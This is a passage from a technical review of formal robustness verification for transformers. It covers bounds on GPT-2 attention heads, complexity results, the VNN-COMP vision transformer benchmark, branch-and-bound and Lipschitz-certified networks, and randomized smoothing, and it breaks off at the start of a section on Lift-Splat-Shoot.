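GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each and token vectors of 768 entries. Ataei ran five short prompts through it and recorded each head's normalized input tokens. For the main tests, Ataei isolated one head and let each token vary within a ball around its recorded vector, with a radius between 0.1% and 5% of that vector's length. The bounds apply to the component of the head's output in the direction of its original output.

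The test leaves out much of the network. The perturbation begins after layer normalization, so the certificates don't have to bound the division in that step. The tokens vary independently, which they would not do in a later layer of a real network. The test also excludes everything after the head, so none of the certificates covers a prediction of the model.

The table compares the methods when each head reads five tokens. Each gap is a share of the output's possible range, and each row is a median over 720 cases. The last column is the median of the per-case ratios, so it differs slightly from the quotient of the columns.

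| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | First-order certificate | Conic certificate | CROWN's gap ÷ conic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.0039 | 4.4 |
| fixed | 1% | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.048 | 4.7 |
| varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 | 7.8 |
| varying | 0.5% | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 | 11.8 |
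| varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 | 22.2 |

The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a varying query and a radius of 1%, CROWN's error is more than twice the output's entire range of movement. CROWN's gap also shrinks at roughly second order in these tests, so its disadvantage is a larger constant. The exact worst case for a varying query is unknown, so the gaps are measured from the highest output a search found. If the true maximum is higher, both gaps are smaller by the same amount and the real ratio is larger than reported.

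α-CROWN's tuning hardly narrowed the difference. On one prompt, running it for 20 to 500 steps changed the median ratio by less than 0.1%, which agrees with the theorem on separate bounds.

CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, while the more accurate conic certificate took a median of 22 seconds with a varying query. With 13 tokens instead of five, the median solving time was 382 seconds, so certifying a head that reads the 196 tokens of a standard vision transformer is infeasible with this version. Ataei describes a sparser program whose size grows linearly with the number of tokens, but does not measure how much accuracy it loses.

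Semidefinite solvers can also make certificates unsound, because they return approximate answers. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the solver's "upper bound" was lower than an output that some input reaches. The final certificates correct for this with a bound that stays valid when the solver is inaccurate, plus an allowance for rounding. The allowance is generous but has not been formally proven sufficient.

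GPT-2's attention was very sensitive. At a radius of 1%, the bounds in a typical case allow some token's attention weight to change about 14-fold. For heads that read 5, 9 or 13 tokens, more than half of the certificates came within 1% of the output's range of movement at a radius of 0.1%, but only 7% did at a radius of 1%. Splitting the score intervals and certifying each part helps. On one prompt at a radius of 1%, 24 semidefinite programs per head cut the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0%. But splitting may not remove the error from the query-key product, because that error depends on the tokens and does not shrink with the score intervals.

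### Two statements about softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi write that transformers remain harder to verify than simpler networks and that softmax attention "is the reason", while Ataei writes that the difficulty lies "not in the softmax". Despite this disagreement, both works prove that when the values are fixed and the scores lie in independent intervals, sorting finds the exact worst case.

The statements concern different questions. Rezazadeh and Davoodi ask why current verifiers fail to certify, and in their one-layer image classifiers a better treatment of softmax raised the certified rate sharply. Ataei asks what makes the exact answer hard to compute for any verifier. Fixing the query makes the problem easy even though softmax remains, and the hardness proof uses only the fact that softmax increases with the score. The sentence on softmax is therefore wrong as a claim about computational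 hardness.

The claim is partly right about existing tools. With a fixed query, the scores contain no product of two varying vectors, yet CROWN's gap was still more than four times the conic one. That excess must come from softmax, the product of weights and values, or treating them separately. Letting the query vary raised CROWN's median gap at a radius of 1% from 0.113 to 2.17. Part of this rise is due to the score intervals, which more than doubled in width when the query could vary.

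Another experiment points to a further source of loose bounds, and what loosens a particular verifier's bounds need not be what makes the problem hard in theory. Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a whole GPT-2 block and ran CROWN on the curved part of the computation up to the next head. The theory predicted bounds a median of 140 times too large, and at the smaller radii CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times worse than predicted. Between 79% and 92% of the predicted excess came from the activation functions in the feed-forward part and the products of attention weights and values. The rest came from softmax, layer normalization and the query-key products.

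### Whole transformers

Other complexity results concern entire transformers but usually address a broader question than local robustness. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether there is any text that makes a given transformer answer "yes". A method that could verify arbitrary properties would have to answer this question.

If the text can be any length, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. The proof builds a transformer that accepts a text only if the text describes a valid tiling, an arrangement of tiles in which all neighbours match. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an arrangement exists. The transformer needs position vectors that contain ever larger numbers, and either exact arithmetic or a precision that grows with the length of the text. A length limit makes the problem decidable. It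 is then NP-complete if the size of the problem counts the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder, if it counts only the digits needed to write the limit down. Computing with a fixed number of bits also makes the problem decidable, but it can still be NEXPTIME-hard.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that, for a related model, checking whether a transformer accepts any text, or whether two transformers accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, a still higher class. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for these problems needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. A small transformer can count so high that the shortest text it accepts is doubly exponentially long. In Sälzer and colleagues' model with fixed precision and repeating position vectors, a transformer that accepts any text at all accepts one of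 at most exponential length. The difference probably arises because Bergsträßer and colleagues' transformers can restrict attention to earlier or later positions, which gives them another way to use word order.

All these hardness proofs replace softmax with hard attention, which uses only the tokens with the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results hold for softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite work that extends expressivity limits from hard-attention transformers to fixed-precision softmax transformers, but they prove EXPSPACE-completeness only for hard attention.

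The proofs also concern methods that are both sound and complete. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the transformer verifiers of 2020 and 2021 are incomplete, so the proofs do not apply to them directly. But Ataei's approximation theorem covers incomplete verifiers, because it limits how tight any fast bound can be on every head.

The most extreme hardness results depend on unlimited input length, so they don't apply to image transformers, which always take the same number of tokens. If pixels have 8-bit values, one run of the network is enough to check whether a proposed image is misclassified, so the search for a counterexample is in NP. The search is also in NP for ReLU networks, and verifiers already settle many of those cases in practice despite the worst-case hardness.

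## The vision transformer benchmark of the verification competition

Hardness proofs describe the worst case and give little indication of how many images a verifier can settle on a trained network in a reasonable time. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, measures this for vision transformers. Its organizers run every tool on the same networks, under the same time limits and on rented machines of equal cost. The competition's vision transformer benchmark, ViT, dates from 2023. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed it, and their tool has the highest score on it.

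### Two small networks

The benchmark contains two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each takes 3,072 inputs, three colour values for each of the 32 × 32 pixels in a picture. The table shows the settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 competition.

| Setting | Large-patch network | Small-patch network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
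| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Radius used in adversarial training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval term in training | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. With 16 patches, an attention head computes about 256 scores, compared with 38,416 in a standard vision transformer. During training, the interval term penalizes a network when interval arithmetic gives a poor bound on its margin, which favors weights that verifiers can bound more tightly.

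The benchmark has 100 images for each of its two networks, and a tool has 100 seconds per image to prove local robustness at ε = 1/255. The 200 images can take about five and a half hours, and the competition's rules limit a whole benchmark to six. The 100-second limit therefore probably has more to do with the six-hour limit than with how long a proof needs.

### Which images the benchmark leaves out

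The proposers drew the 200 images at random, 100 per network, from the test images that remained after two filters. The first filter removed every image for which a gradient-based attack with 100 steps and 1,000 random starting points found a misclassified neighbour. This presumably also removed images that the network gets wrong without any change. The second removed every image that a plain version of CROWN could already certify.

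A score on this benchmark is therefore not a certified rate. Suppose two networks each classify 600 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the attack breaks 100 of the 600 on each network. Plain CROWN then certifies 400 of the remaining 500 images for the first network and 50 for the second. A tool that proves 60% of what is left gets the same score on both networks, but the certified total is 460 images (46% of the test set) for the first and 320 (32%) for the second. Converting the score into a certified rate, or comparing it with rates on unfiltered images in other experiments, requires the number of images that each filter removed.

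The filtering left 200 images on which the attack found no counterexample. Many of the unsolved ones are therefore probably robust, with bounds too loose to prove it, though some may have a counterexample that the attack missed. The highest achievable score may be lower than 200.

Excluding images with easily found counterexamples also weakens the competition's check on soundness, because the competition penalizes a wrong proof only if another tool produces a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. Tools do sometimes report wrong proofs. The 2025 competition included a separate set of 50 problems, built so that every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs on these problems and CORA reported 18, all of them wrong. The problems used simple ReLU networks, so the errors don't show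 that either tool produces wrong proofs for transformers.

### Splitting intervals inside a transformer

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles networks like these. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers mostly split ReLUs at zero, but GenBaB can split the input of any nonlinear operation at any point.

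The verifier starts with ordinary linear bound propagation and uses branch and bound only if the lower bound on the margin is not positive. In each round, it picks one neuron, splits its interval in two, and computes a new lower bound for each half, using adjustable multipliers for the new constraint as in the β-CROWN method of Wang and colleagues. The graphics card processes many subproblems at once.

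GenBaB splits the neurons that feed a nonlinear operation instead of the operation itself, because one neuron often feeds several operations. In attention, each entry of a query is multiplied by the matching entry of every key, so splitting the interval of one query entry tightens the bounds on a product for every token. To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of the other neurons after a split. The planes in later layers are therefore based on the loose intervals from the initial pass until GenBaB splits their inputs too.

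Splitting helps a product less than it helps a ReLU, because halving the interval of q only halves the largest error of a plane for qk. Splitting can still recover connections between products that separate planes lose. Ataei's four-product example had the sum

u₁v₁ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ − u₂v₂,

with every entry between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 2, while separate planes give 4. If a verifier splits u₁ at zero, the best planes give 3 in each half. If it also splits u₂ at zero, there are four subproblems, and in each of them the best planes give exactly 2. For u₁ and u₂ both positive, these planes are

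- u₁v₁ ≤ u₁
- u₂v₁ ≤ u₂
- u₁v₂ ≤ 1 − u₁ + v₂
- −u₂v₂ ≤ 1 − u₂ − v₂

and their right-hand sides add up to 2. Two splits are enough here because the query has two entries. For a query with 64 entries, splitting every entry at zero produces 2⁶⁴ subproblems, the same number of sign patterns that makes the problem hard in theory.

### Choosing planes, neurons and split points

For each product, GenBaB mixes the two upper planes from the 2020 work, does the same with the two lower planes, and tunes the proportions to raise the bound on the margin. It already used these mixtures in 2024, before Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues presented them for language models in 2026. Their gains over fixed planes may not carry over to a comparison with α,β-CROWN.

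GenBaB must choose which neuron to split from thousands of candidates in a transformer. Computing the exact effect of each split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During the initial pass, it stores a lower and an upper linear function of the pixels for every neuron it might split. To rate a candidate, it recomputes the relaxations of the operations that directly follow the neuron, which gives a linear bound on the margin in terms of that neuron. It then replaces the neuron with its stored function of the pixels, which skips all the layers in between, and takes the smallest value over the permitted images. An older rule, designed for ReLU networks, goes back only one layer and drops the remaining linear terms.

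The best split point for a single product is the middle of the interval, but for the exponential in softmax it is higher, because the curve bends most at the upper end. Between −2 and 2, for example, the area between a chord above the exponential and a tangent at the midpoint below it is 11.0. Splitting at 0 and drawing new lines in each part reduces the total area to 3.35, while splitting at 0.6 reduces it to 2.56. GenBaB computes the best points for a grid of possible intervals once per network, stores them in a table, and looks up the nearest entry whenever it needs a split point. Computing the table took 746 seconds for the vision transformers.

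None of these choices can make a proof unsound, because the two parts always cover the whole interval, but a poor choice can waste a lot of time. On a fully connected network with four layers of 100 neurons and a sine activation, branch and bound with the older rule and midpoint splits verified 9 of 100 images. The shortcut raised this to 56, and the precomputed split points raised it to 60.

### How much splitting adds

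Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers of their own, trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial images. The networks have one or two layers, three or six attention heads, and ReLU activations in the feed-forward blocks. They may use layer normalization, as is standard, since their listed operations include squares and square roots, which batch normalization does not need. The radius was again 1/255, but the time limit was 300 seconds per image on an older graphics card.

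As in the competition, the test left out images that plain CROWN could certify and images on which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining images, up to 100 per network, each method verified. DeepT is the zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues.

| Network | Images left | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
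| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| All four | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Branch and bound raises the number of verified images from 22 to 242, or from 7% to 81% of the images left after filtering. The relative gain would be smaller across the whole test set, because the filter removed the images that plain CROWN can verify. Without branch and bound, the verifier could therefore succeed only on the remaining images for which tuned bounds are enough.

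Almost all of the gain comes from the feed-forward blocks. Splitting only ReLUs verifies 235 images, and also splitting the products, exponentials and divisions adds seven. The ReLUs may cause most of the looseness that remains after tuning. This would agree with Ataei's test on GPT-2, where the feed-forward activations and the products of attention weights and values accounted for most of the predicted excess. Alternatively, splits inside attention may help but tighten the bounds too slowly to verify many more images within 300 seconds. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

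Shi and colleagues' results on LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, give some support to the second explanation. LSTMs multiply varying quantities but contain no ReLUs. Splitting raised the number of verified images only from 82 to 84 on one network, 16 to 20 on another and 9 to 14 on a third, although attacks had failed on 98 to 100 images for each network. LSTMs also apply the same layer repeatedly, which lets errors build up, so the products may not be the only reason.

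The ReLU result matters for standard vision transformers because their feed-forward blocks usually use GeLU, a smooth activation that splitting cannot make exact. On fully connected networks with four GeLU layers, splitting still raised the number of verified images from 44 to 82 at 100 neurons per layer, but only from 27 to 39 at 500. The gain also depends on the radius. With 100 neurons per layer, splitting raised the count from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

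Shi and colleagues also ran GenBaB on the three MNIST classifiers of Wei and colleagues, which have a single attention layer and two or four tokens. They used the first 500 images without filtering, at ε = 0.02.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

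On the small and medium networks, GenBaB comes close to the upper bound given by the attack. On the large network, it leaves 250 images undecided, half of the test set. α,β-CROWN without splitting does worse on this network than the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, so a better starting relaxation for softmax might still help branch and bound here.

### The competition scores

Three tools had results on the ViT benchmark in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues place it in the "extended" track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams voted for.

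| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Share of the 200 images | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 0 | 62.5% | with graphics card |
| PyRAT | 83 | 0 | 41.5% | processors only |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 0 | 33.5% | with graphics card |

No tool found a counterexample, as expected after the filtering. PyRAT's result is notable because it ran on 64 ordinary processors, while the other two tools had a graphics card. The organizers treat these machines as equal because they cost the same to rent, but bound propagation usually benefits greatly from a graphics card. NeuralSAT borrows from programs that solve logic puzzles. It treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable and learns from failed combinations which ones it can skip.

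α,β-CROWN left 75 images unsettled. PyRAT or NeuralSAT may have proved some of them, so at most 75 remain open across the three tools. α,β-CROWN's score is lower than GenBaB's 81% on the four networks of 2024, but this is weak evidence about progress because the networks differ and the competition allows only a third as much time per image.

The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Its organizers intended to keep largely to the procedures of recent years (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Newer tools may therefore already have passed the 2025 scores.

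### Larger transformers with five inputs

Another benchmark in the competition, cGAN, also contains vision transformers, and three tools solved it completely. A conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator generates a camera image of the road with a vehicle at a specified distance. The discriminator predicts whether an image is real and estimates the vehicle's distance.

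The benchmark joins the two into one network, whose five inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings in the image. The property to verify is that the estimated distance stays within a given range around the requested one while all five inputs vary within small intervals. The benchmark includes both convolutional networks and vision transformers, with images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

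Kaulen and colleagues give a single range of sizes for all the networks in this benchmark, from 500,000 to 68 million parameters, with no separate figure for the transformers. Even the smallest transformer here must therefore have more than six times as many parameters as the networks in the ViT benchmark. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved all 21 problems, proving nine and finding counterexamples for twelve. Six of the seven tools also solved all 60 problems in LinearizeNN, an aircraft taxiing benchmark that has four inputs and lists a vision transformer among its components.

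The main reason is that a verifier can split the inputs themselves. Cutting each of five input intervals into eight pieces gives 32,768 small boxes, which a modern machine can process in batches. With 3,072 pixel values, cutting each interval once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. A verifier for pixel changes therefore has to split neurons instead, which is practical only if a few splits are enough.

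Smaller input boxes also tighten the bounds at every product, exponential and activation in the network, because the verifier recomputes all the intervals from the smaller box. For the product x² with x between −1 and 1, the equal mixture of the two lower planes gave a bound of −1. If the verifier cuts the range of x into eight equal pieces, the worst bound in any piece is −1/32. The size of the network affects how long each box takes, but it doesn't multiply the number of possible boxes the way an extra input does.

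SobolBox, another competition entry, shows how well sampling can work when a network has few inputs. It treats the network as a black box, evaluates it at well-spread points, and improves the worst ones by local search. Its claims of a proof are unsound because it never checks the space between the points. Still, on the cGAN benchmark it solved 19 of the 21 problems and found 10 of the 12 counterexamples. But on a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and only about 4,000 parameters, it found 215 of the 647 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

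Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty for larger networks too. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark uses convolutional networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the same 3,072 inputs and the same 100 seconds per image, and its proposers also removed the images that CROWN certifies easily. α,β-CROWN settled 129 of its 200 problems, or 64.5%, almost the same as its rate on vision transformers with a few tens of thousands of parameters. The comparison is loose, because the permitted change to the input may differ and 29 of the 129 answers were counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed only a single pixel to change.

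The difficulty of verification depends on the width of the input ranges as well as the number of inputs. The networks in a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, and PyRAT solved eight. The inputs in this benchmark range over all the states the system can reach within its limits, while the cGAN inputs vary only slightly.

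The cGAN proofs are also limited to images that the generator can produce from its five input numbers. Adding noise to individual pixels generally produces an image outside that set, and the proofs apply to a real photograph only if the generator can reproduce it. A safety argument based on these proofs therefore depends on the generator, but the certificate does not show that the generator's images resemble what a camera on the road would record. The competition's camera-motion benchmark avoids a learned generator by deriving its images from a scanned room.

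## Transformers redesigned to be easier to certify

The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization and training on interval bounds to make verification easier, but they keep softmax attention. Other researchers have changed the attention. Some replace softmax with a function that an exact solver can handle. Others cap how fast the network's output can change with its input, which reduces certification to a single division.

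### Sparsemax and exact answers

Sparsemax, like softmax, turns scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with 0:

aᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

For the scores 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, τ is 0.1 and the sparsemax weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while softmax gives 0.56, 0.31 and 0.14. As long as the same tokens have positive weights, each sparsemax weight is a linear function of the scores. Sparsemax is therefore piecewise linear, like ReLU, and a verifier can treat it exactly by considering one piece at a time.

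*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to compute the smallest input change that makes a transformer answer wrongly. It formulates this as an optimization problem with variables for the values inside the network. Binary variables record the order of the scores, which tokens have positive weights, and which ReLUs are active. Exact quadratic constraints represent the products of queries with keys and of weights with values. The solver Gurobi searches the resulting mixed-integer quadratically constrained program by branch and bound. If the search finishes, it returns the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input.

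The network predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. Its input is ten time steps of 14 measurements, such as speed and distance to the lane centre, rather than an image. The measurements come from drone recordings of motorway traffic. The network has one layer, two attention heads with four entries each, and no division in its layer normalization. Liao and colleagues let only the last time step change and kept its two yes-or-no measurements fixed, so at most 12 numbers varied. The optimization program still had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

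The plain program took 2,367 seconds on average over five test cases with input changes of up to 0.05 in the ℓ1 norm, and some runs hit a time limit of about an hour. Liao and colleagues then added tighter intervals for the sparsemax weights and searched outwards from the original input in steps of 0.01. The average fell to 223 seconds, and the slowest case took 644.

Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task. The sparsemax transformer predicted the direction of departure correctly in 98.31% of cases, against 97.95% for the same design with softmax and 97.46% for a fully connected network of similar size. Despite its higher accuracy, the sparsemax transformer was no more robust than the fully connected network. On 60 inputs that both classified correctly, the nearest misclassified input was farther away for the transformer in 26 cases and closer in 32, with two ties. Liao and colleagues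 then trained five networks of each kind and tested 20 inputs on each. At a radius of 0.01, all 100 results were robust for the fully connected networks, but only 69 were for the transformers. The method is exact, so the 31 failures are not due to loose bounds.

The encoding grows too quickly for a camera network. Sorting n scores takes n² binary variables, and a head sorts once for each of its n queries. Ten tokens and two heads therefore require 2,000 variables, most of the total, while the 196 tokens of a standard vision transformer require about 7.5 million per head in every layer. The formula with τ also determines the weights without sorting and needs only one binary variable per weight, or 38,416 per head. But with 64 entries per query, each head would still contain about 2.5 million products of queries and keys. Ataei's hardness proof relies on such products, and between 0 and 1,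 sparsemax weights also rise with their scores, so the exact problem probably remains hard.

### Certification by one division

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, for some fixed number L. If a classifier's score vector has this property under the ℓ2 norm, a certificate follows directly from its margin m over the runner-up. When the score vector moves by a length t, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·t. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

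m / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. Computing it takes one run of the network and one division, with no bound propagation or splitting. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that this guarantee takes the least computation of any currently known.

A small L is hard to find. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, but for ordinary networks this product is usually far too large to be useful. A large margin does not make up for a large L. Brau and colleagues give the example of a standard convolutional network whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image. Researchers therefore limit each layer's constant during training and add a loss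 that pushes the margin above √2·L times the radius they want to certify.

### Why ordinary attention has no constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The reason can be seen in an example with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, R and −R, in which the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The first token's scores are all 0, so it gives all three tokens equal weight and its output is 0. If the first token moves to a small number δ, its scores for the other two become δR and −δR. The weights shift towards R, and the output moves by about (1 + 2R²)/3 times δ, a factor that grows without limit as R increases.

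Attention's output can change at an unbounded rate because the attention score multiplies two tokens and the resulting weight multiplies a third. Softmax itself is bounded. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and measurements on vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters stayed below that value.

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance:

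sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d.

They also use the same matrix for queries and keys, so each token is at distance zero from itself and gives itself at least as much weight as it gives any other token. Distant tokens get almost no weight. The table shows how fast the first output changes in the three-token example.

| R | Dot-product attention | Distance-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.25 |
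| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

The rate for distance-based attention never exceeds about 1.65 in this example, whatever R is.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the general bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. By Kim and colleagues' formula, the Lipschitz constant of a layer with 196 tokens and 64 entries per head is at most about 24 times the norms of its weight matrices. If all 40,000 cells of a 200 × 200 map attended to one another, the factor would be about 780, and the factors of successive layers multiply.

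Pixel values are bounded, so an ordinary transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on real images. Castin, Ablin and Peyré show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, for bounded inputs, the constant of dot-product attention is at most √n times a factor that does not depend on the number of tokens n. This factor depends on how large the inputs can be, so a small constant is hard to guarantee in later layers. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) instead uses the attention weights at a given input to bound the constant near that input. A certificate based on this local constant would need a bound that holds throughout the permitted neighbourhood.

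### Certified accuracy

*CertViT* (2023) uses distance-based attention in image classifiers, including pretrained ones, whose dot-product attention it converts. It reports that simply forcing the Lipschitz constant down leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low. LipsFormer (2023) compares only the directions of queries and keys and drops the division in layer normalization. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), LipsFormer's Lipschitz constant is provably bounded, but the LipsFormer paper doesn't report certified accuracy.

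The best recent results come from networks without attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) let tokens exchange information by moving some of each token's features to neighbouring positions. This rearrangement never enlarges a change in the features, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. *LipNeXt* keeps its weight matrices orthogonal during training, so they also preserve lengths. Hu and colleagues call the network convolution-free and take its overall design from earlier certified networks, so it is a vision transformer only in a loose sense.

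The table gives clean accuracy followed by the certified rate for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Both count misclassified images as failures. For comparison, the table includes BRONet, the convolutional network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small images, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes of full-sized photographs.

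| Network | Attention | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | distance-based | 75.1% / 33.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% | – |
| LipShiFT | none | 71.8% / 63.2% | 36.2% / 28.1% | – |
| LipNeXt | none | 85.0% / 73.2% | 45.5% / 35.0% | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| BRONet | none | 81.6% / 70.6% | 41.2% / 29.0% | 49.3% / 37.6% |

An ordinary vision transformer with 86 million parameters classifies roughly 80% of ImageNet images correctly, but this method certifies none of them because the network has no usable Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt used two billion parameters to reach 57.0%. At a radius of 1, a version trained for that radius classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified rate at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

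CertViT, the only network in the table with attention, has a much lower certified rate than the others, and its rate on Tiny ImageNet is almost zero. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

The LipShiFT rates also need some caution, because the Lipschitz constant behind them may be too small, which would make every certified radius too large. Training uses dropout, which switches off a random share of values, but the whole network runs at test time. Menon and colleagues still multiply the constant by one minus the dropout rate when they certify, and they justify this empirically, not with a proof. In one of their tests, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified rate, which they attribute to this scaling. They also estimate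 the constants of individual layers by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network left 65.0% of images correctly classified, slightly more than the certified 63.2%, so the attacks did not expose an error.

Brau and colleagues describe work that found serious errors of this kind in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier certified network. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

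### What the radii mean for a camera network

The ℓ2 radii limit the overall change to an image, whereas the 1/255 used in the verification competition limits the change to each value. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 of a brightness step (1/255) each, or a single value to change by 36 steps. Changing every value by a full step gives an ℓ2 length of 55.4/255, so a certificate at 72/255 covers the competition's perturbation.

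By this measure, networks built for certification do very well on small images. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with additional generated images, classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 68.6% at 72/255. The competition's vision transformers classify fewer than 68.6% of images correctly, but they are thousands of times smaller.

The conversion becomes much less favourable as images grow. For six full-sized nuScenes camera images, a change of one brightness step in every input value has an ℓ2 length of about 20. Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, about a twentieth of that length. A larger input doesn't necessarily produce a larger margin, so a constrained driving network could probably be certified only against changes to a few pixels or changes well below one brightness step.

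The method suits networks with many outputs. Brau and colleagues mention Lipschitz-bounded networks that segment medical images by assigning a class to every pixel. A BEV network built this way could compute a radius for each of its 40,000 map cells in one pass, perhaps even while driving. Its designers would have to retrain every part under the constraint and replace the view transformation if it relies on attention. Moving features to neighbouring positions may work in the image backbone, but a map cell has to gather features from particular places in particular cameras. The fall from roughly 80% to 57% on ImageNet suggests how much the constraint could reduce accuracy.

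### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no redesign, because it treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up p_B, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee is probabilistic because p_A and p_B are estimated from a finite sample, and it applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. Smoothing would work with any BEV architecture, but 1,000 noisy copies of each frame at ten frames per second would mean 10,000 runs per second. The network would also have to stay accurate under the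 noise, which probably requires retraining. To cover a change of one brightness step in every pixel of all six cameras at the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 16 times the full brightness range. Even if the winning class had a probability of 99.999%, σ would be almost five times that range, and the noise would hide almost all of the image.

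## Lift-Splat-Shoot: moving camera features to the ground plane by predicted depth

*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020), the first of the two driving networks examined here, builds its map without attention. It estimates how far away each part of an image is and uses that estimate to place the part's features on the ground plane. Most of the network consists of convolutions, but the step that carries features to the map applies a softmax and then multiplies the result by another uncertain value, the same combination that makes attention hard to bound.

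### From camera images to map cells

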